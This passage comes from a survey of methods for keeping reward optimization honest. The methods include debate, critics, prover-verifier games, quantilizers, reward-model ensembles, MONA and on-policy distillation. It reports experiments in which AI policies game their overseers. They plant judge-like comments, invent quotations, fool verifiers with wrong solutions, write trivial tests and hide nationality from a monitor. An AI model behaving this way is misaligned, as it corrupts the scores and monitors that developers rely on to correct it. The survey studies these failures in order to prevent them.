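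None of the policies became detectably better at solving new problems. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points when Wang rewarded correct answers instead. The judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so these results may understate what a large judge can do.

### Help with answers that nobody optimized

Many studies of assisted judges use answers from a model that never trained against the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score for telling right from wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

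Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, judges checked solutions much less after receiving a critic's claims.

Whether the judge is a person or a model may also matter. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people revise their mistaken judgments during a debate, but weaker models don't. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented flaws.

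Such studies measure whether help is useful to a judge that no model has yet learned to exploit. During optimization, the policy learns which answers the judge accepts and a trained critic learns which objections it believes, so the same judge may become less accurate.

### Training models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a version of DPO to train debaters to win, and left the judge unchanged. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

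During this training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers trained a single "consultant" to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The rate at which the consultant persuaded the judge rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they did before training, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself. The debaters' success also transferred to a different judge much better than the consultant's did, which suggests the consultant had learned quirks of one judge.

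However, refutation seems to have contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Much of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. This may not carry over to tasks where the judge already has all the evidence and can't follow the reasoning.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested such a task with hard math problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve problems and to criticize solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The solver's reward was the fraction $r$ of the judge's eight votes that favored it, and the critic's reward was $1-r$.

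Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. The policy learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining.

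| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the stability may come from gentler training.

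When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, its accuracy fell faster. The critic then began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the policy almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

### When the critic exploits the judge

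The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that the players in debate training will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Christiano had earlier proposed a much stricter limit, under which the overseer would read only inputs from a set small enough for developers to check its behavior. He guessed that 100 million possible inputs would probably be safe and $10^{30}$ would not. Those numbers correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, both far shorter than a 150-word criticism.

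Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier math problems and got a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious criticisms. The same training run can therefore produce a better policy and a worse judge.

A critic also has to keep learning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues got no better results with a fixed critic than with none. They also trained critics separately, using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so accurately, while one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. A critic that can tell which solutions are correct may therefore still fail to help the judge do so.

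### Retraining the judge on its failures

In the debate experiments, the judge had help but was never retrained on its mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained their judge, the verifier, over several rounds. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded for convincing the verifier that its solutions to grade-school math problems were correct. In its helpful role, the solutions had to be correct, and in its sneaky role, they had to be wrong. The researchers trained each new verifier on labeled solutions from the earlier provers.

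Within a round, the verifier eventually scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to reach this point. The verifiers also became better at picking a correct solution from an equal mix of right and wrong ones.

When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute, new sneaky provers could still beat it until the fourth round. When it had a hundredth, none of them beat it after the initial round within 8,000 training steps. Unexpectedly, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar model, though they had not tuned the settings for each size. If they are right, amplification may have the same problem, because it builds its judge from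 copies of the policy.

People with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds of training. They judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method needs correct answers to train the verifier, while amplification is meant for questions where nobody has them. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model that learns to explain clearly on checkable problems will also do so on problems that can't be checked, but they did not test this.

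### Arguments that nobody can fault

In the experiments above, a good critic could usually point to a mistake. In 2020, Barnes described a harder case, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion and neither side knows which step is wrong. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but can't show the judge why. Arnesen and colleagues caution that models stronger than theirs might learn to win this way.

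Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and every step looks 99% likely to be true. An honest debater who has to name the flaw has one chance in 100 of choosing the false step. The other 99 times, the judge finds the chosen step sound and sides with the dishonest debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which Elasky and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the risk from persuasive arguments that are hard to evaluate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover can then challenge a probability that seems wrong. If the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

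$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the argument fails to establish its conclusion even though nobody has found the false step.

The same calculation can count against an honest prover. If the correct probability for each step is 99.9%, the conclusion has a 90% chance of being true, but an estimator who underestimates each step by less than one percentage point gives the conclusion only 37%. The theoretical guarantee for prover-estimator debate therefore requires the honest side to have an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. For many true claims, a model may be unable to find such an argument.

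## Can one keep the gains of rewards and limit the exploitation?

Debate, critics and retraining still leave an overseer with some errors, so developers can also change how training uses the overseer's scores. Most of these changes give the policy less room to exploit errors, but they also lose some of the improvement that rewards could bring.

### Staying near the starting policy

The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, and how much it helps depends on how the run would have gone without it. In the earlier worked example, where the overseer overrates a worthless answer that has a 0.1% probability at the start, a moderate penalty worked better than a much stronger or weaker one.

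The penalty therefore helps runs that would otherwise go past the peak and holds back runs that would never reach it. This may be why the evidence conflicts. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse under the weakest penalties, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did no better than stopping early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks in which a fixed rule checks the answer. Such a rule usually leaves less to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues consider dropping it riskier when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the score.

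The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" for this reason. The penalty can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Developers have only rough guidance, such as Aouad and colleagues' rule, on how strong to make it.

When an overseer only accepts or rejects answers, the exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. So if 12.8% of the accepted answers are wrong at the start, the same share is wrong at the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested how far ordinary gradient training departs from this. They trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems, with an overseer that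 accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem.

When a different wrong answer was accepted on each problem, the share of wrong answers fell from about 12.8% to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. The problems share the model's parameters, so each problem where an answer is rejected makes the model less likely to give it on the others. This fits Zhang's finding that buggy programs did not spread when each earned a reward on only one task. But at high learning rates, even a wrong answer accepted on only one problem became more common.

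Ackermann and colleagues propose steering the policy away from places where the score is likely to be wrong. They argue that exploited errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer changes the score a great deal. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty for steepness from the average score $J$:

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2.$$

In one run, a model with half a billion parameters learned to fool a judge with 1.5 billion, even though the judge had the correct answers. The gradient grew as the true reward collapsed, and the new penalty prevented both. It outperformed a KL penalty across the experiments and let the policy move further from its starting point. However, it doesn't protect against broad, flat errors, which could include a judge's steady preference for longer answers.

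### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single output can become. *New paper* (2015), from the research institute MIRI, introduces the idea, which Jessica Taylor developed there. A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction $q$ of their probability, keeping their relative frequencies, instead of choosing the output with the highest score.

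Since the top fraction has total probability $q$, restricting the policy to it multiplies each output's probability by at most $1/q$. Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that the score ignores. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c].$$

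With $q = 0.01$, the expected damage can rise at most a hundredfold. If the starting policy does an average of $1 of unnoticed damage per task, the quantilizer does an average of at most $100. An accident that the starting policy causes once in a million tasks happens at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the damage is or how the overseer misjudges it.

In the worked example, the top 1% contains the worthless answer's 0.1% and 0.9% from the good answer:

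| $q$ | Good answer | Poor answer | Worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No method can match a quantilizer's guarantee and get a higher average score. If a method raises an output's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$, the guarantee fails when only that output is harmful. Within that limit, the highest average score comes from raising the probability of the top-scoring outputs by the full factor, as a quantilizer does.

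Best-of-$n$ works almost as a quantilizer does. It can select an output only if that output appears among the $n$ draws, so no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw. A KL penalty doesn't limit how much more likely an individual output can become. With 100 draws, best-of-$n$ gives the worthless answer 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer. A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* recommended best-of-$n$ as a simpler substitute.

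The guarantee weakens when a system makes many choices. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each of which the starting policy takes 1% of the time, and each step is the highest-scoring option at that point. The starting policy would carry out the plan once in ten billion attempts. If the system quantilizes each step at $q = 0.01$, it takes every step with certainty. Quantilizing over complete plans would keep the chance to at most one in 100 million, but the system would have to rank whole plans in advance.

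The guarantee also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the score plus a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average score minus $k/q$. But suppose the top-scoring 1% of demonstrations each do 99 points of hidden harm and the others do one point of hidden good. The hidden part then averages zero, so the demonstrations look safe, yet a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would copy only the harmful ones.

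Carey proves that only exact imitation has a guarantee if hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large. *When to use quantilization* describes this assumption as the appropriate one for a fully autonomous system, whose actions can have complicated effects long afterward.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a robot was supposed to walk but earned its score by leaning forward. Reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only on the walking task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Only the pinball game, one of these two, met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% came to about four, which may have been too few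 to learn from.

### Imitating the best samples

Carey built these quantilizers by ranking the demonstrations and training a model to imitate only the best ones. Developers can do the same with a policy's own outputs. If they filter once and the model imitates perfectly, the result is a quantilizer. But they often repeat the filtering and training with samples from the new policy, as Uesato and colleagues did with solutions to math problems.

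After $k$ rounds that each keep the top fraction $q$, an output can be up to $(1/q)^k$ times as likely as it was at the start. If each round in the worked example keeps the top half, the worthless answer's share doubles every round, from 0.1% at the start to 51% after nine rounds and 100% after ten. Every round uses the ordinary imitation loss, but repeated filtering has the same effect as strong reward optimization. To keep the original guarantee, developers have to count the rounds together, so two rounds at $q = 0.1$ count as one round at $q = 0.01$.

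### Distrusting high scores

A reward model's scores are most suspect when they are high and the output is unusual. One can check them by training several reward models and lowering the score when they disagree. Suppose two of five models give a worthless answer 1.5, the other three give it 0, and all five give a good answer about 1. The worthless answer's average score is 0.6 and its lowest is 0, so it ranks below the good answer on both measures. If all five models give the worthless answer 1.5, it ranks above the good answer on both.

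*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied such ensembles. The latter found that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can all favor, say, longer answers, in which case their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Using different training data may not be enough either, since Zhou's convincing wrong answers also fooled models from other families.

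Huang, Block and colleagues, who showed that best-of-$n$ can get worse with more draws, proposed a pessimistic way of selecting outputs that keeps them close to the starting policy. To see how this can work, use their coverage $C^\pi$ as the penalty in place of the KL divergence and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^\pi, \qquad C^\pi = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

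The same calculation as for the KL penalty gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor now grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, which makes rarity a much better protection. In the worked example, the worthless answer draws level with the good one when $\beta$ falls to about 0.001. If it were a thousand times rarer, $\beta$ would have to be a thousand times smaller. Under a KL penalty, the same change in rarity only lowers the threshold from 0.08 to 0.038.

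*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score before best-of-$n$ selects an output. The main difficulty is getting the measure this requires, one that detects unfamiliar outputs. Another option is to limit the number of draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has a single peak, which makes the best setting easier to find.

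Discouraging unfamiliar outputs suppresses good ones as well as bad ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that uniformly weaker optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, and favors shortening the period over which a system optimizes.

### Fresh judgments during training

Developers can allow more optimization if they correct the reward model as the policy changes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this for cases where experts can judge the work but have time for only a few outputs. Claude Opus models stood in for the experts. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment research experiments. A copy of each policy served as its reward model.

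Ye and Benton trained the policy against this weak judge, collected the expert's written criticism of the policy's latest outputs, updated the judge and continued. They compared the results with training on the expert's own scores, which took around 100,000 judgments. The table shows how much of the improvement from that training each method recovered, and how many fewer expert judgments it needed:

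| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with updated written criteria | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on the criticism | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Updating the written criteria helped little after the first round. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better, provided it learned from the expert's explanations. When Ye and Benton trained the judge to predict only the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps of every update. Like Wolf and colleagues, they also found overoptimization difficult to reverse, so the timing of the updates matters.

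The experiment ran each method only once or twice. It also used the expert's score as the true reward, so it can't reveal the expert's mistakes. If a story impressed Opus for a bad reason, fresh feedback from Opus would have taught the judge to make the same mistake.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every step without new human judgments. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity. After each step, R2M trains the reward model to widen the gap between the answers it scored highest and lowest. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, from 30.2% to 38.2%. Updating only the reward model's final layer, without the internal activity, gave 31.8%. The reward model's accuracy on human preferences rose from 72.3%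 to 78.6%.

The policy's internal activity therefore seems to contain useful information about quality. But the reward model's training labels come from its own scores, so if it consistently gives the worthless answer the top score, the update trains it to prefer that answer. R2M may keep a reward model from becoming outdated, but correcting a consistent error requires outside judgment.

### Rewarding one step at a time

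Some exploits need several steps, such as weakening a test before taking it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to remove the incentive for these exploits even when the overseer can't detect them. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action partly for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action $a$ in situation $s$ earns only

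$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Approval-based amplification scores a single answer in a similar way, and MONA extends this to every step of a longer task.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 in the first step and trivial ones earn 0.8, but the program passes only 60% of the thorough tests, earning 0.6, and all of the trivial ones, earning 1.0. The trivial tests earn more in total, 1.8 compared with 1.5, so ordinary training favors them. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, so it favors the thorough tests. In the experiment, the model given ordinary training did learn to write trivial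 tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

In a second test, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its choice of words, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without information about nationality.

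The third test was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the original runs, an agent given ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA agent's approval came from a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced that overseer with a trained model, the best agent still never exploited the camera but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

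MONA depends on approval that doesn't draw on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried computing the approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring the result. The policy then learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the copy's decisions responded to tone. MONA also can't prevent an exploit that fits into one step. In the programming test, a program could simply list the expected outputs, so the researchers penalized long programs to discourage this.

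In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the method avoided trivial tests if the overseer only checked that tests were correct. Lindner answered that the language model doing the checking probably also favored thoroughness, as a person would. MONA therefore needs the overseer to prefer the honest first step at least slightly, even if the overseer can't explain what is wrong with the alternative.

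They also discussed an overseer who correctly predicts that a plan will succeed but doesn't see that it will succeed by cheating. This overseer approves the first step because the later cheating will make the plan succeed. An overseer with less foresight wouldn't reward the step, and one with more understanding would reject it. Lindner thought a person was unlikely to have this dangerous combination of foresight and ignorance but agreed that a prediction market might. Farquhar and colleagues had listed prediction markets among the possible sources of approval.

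MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned AlphaGo's "move 37", which surprised expert players. Filan objected that experts took the move seriously once they saw it, and suggested training a Go program on the judgment of a strong amateur to measure how far it could surpass that amateur. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

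### Parts that do not train together

Ought makes a similar case for supervising the process by which a system reaches an answer. When the whole system is trained on one final score, a system that only appears to have the right aims can score as well as one that has them. Ought would rather build systems from smaller models with separate jobs that people can check, without training them jointly on the final result. A small model with little memory is also less able to hide knowledge from its overseers. Ought doesn't expect to avoid joint training completely, because so much of machine learning's power comes from it.

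One objection is that the parts may have bad aims of their own, or may combine into a system that is very good at the wrong task. Another comes from the loan experiment, where the model that wrote the summaries learned to exploit the model that made the decisions, even though the decision model was not learning. Keeping the other parts fixed is therefore not enough if a part's reward depends on the final outcome. An overseer must instead judge each part's own work, which requires knowing what good intermediate work looks like.

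### Making imitation the reward

On-policy distillation uses the machinery of reinforcement learning to imitate a teacher model. The policy writes an output, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. As with DAgger, the teacher corrects the policy in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

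Some developers say that a policy can't hack this reward. Added up over an output and averaged over the policy's outputs, it equals

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T).$$

This is never above zero, and it is zero only if the policy matches the teacher exactly. If the policy can match the teacher, no exploit earns more reward than copying the teacher exactly, so in this sense the claim is true.

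The claim depends on subtracting the policy's own log-probability. Suppose a teacher says "I don't know" 4% of the time and otherwise gives one of thousands of correct explanations, each with a probability below 1%. If the reward were only the teacher's log-probability, the policy would maximize it by always saying "I don't know", the teacher's most likely output. With the subtraction, the policy maximizes its reward by giving each answer as often as the teacher does.

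The claim fails if the policy can't match the teacher. In Christiano's example, a robot learning to stack blocks from a person can copy the person's failures, which happen in 5% of trials, but not the fast successes. If the robot always fails, its reward is $\log 0.05$, or about −3.0. If it always stacks slowly, which the person would do once in a million trials, its reward is about −13.8. The robot therefore gets more reward by failing every time, as it would under ordinary imitation.

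Like ordinary imitation, the reward gives full credit for copying the teacher's faults and none for improving on the teacher. A developer who wants better answers can add an overseer's score to the reward, but this is reward optimization with a KL penalty measured from the teacher instead of the starting policy. Answers that the overseer overrates then become more likely, as before.
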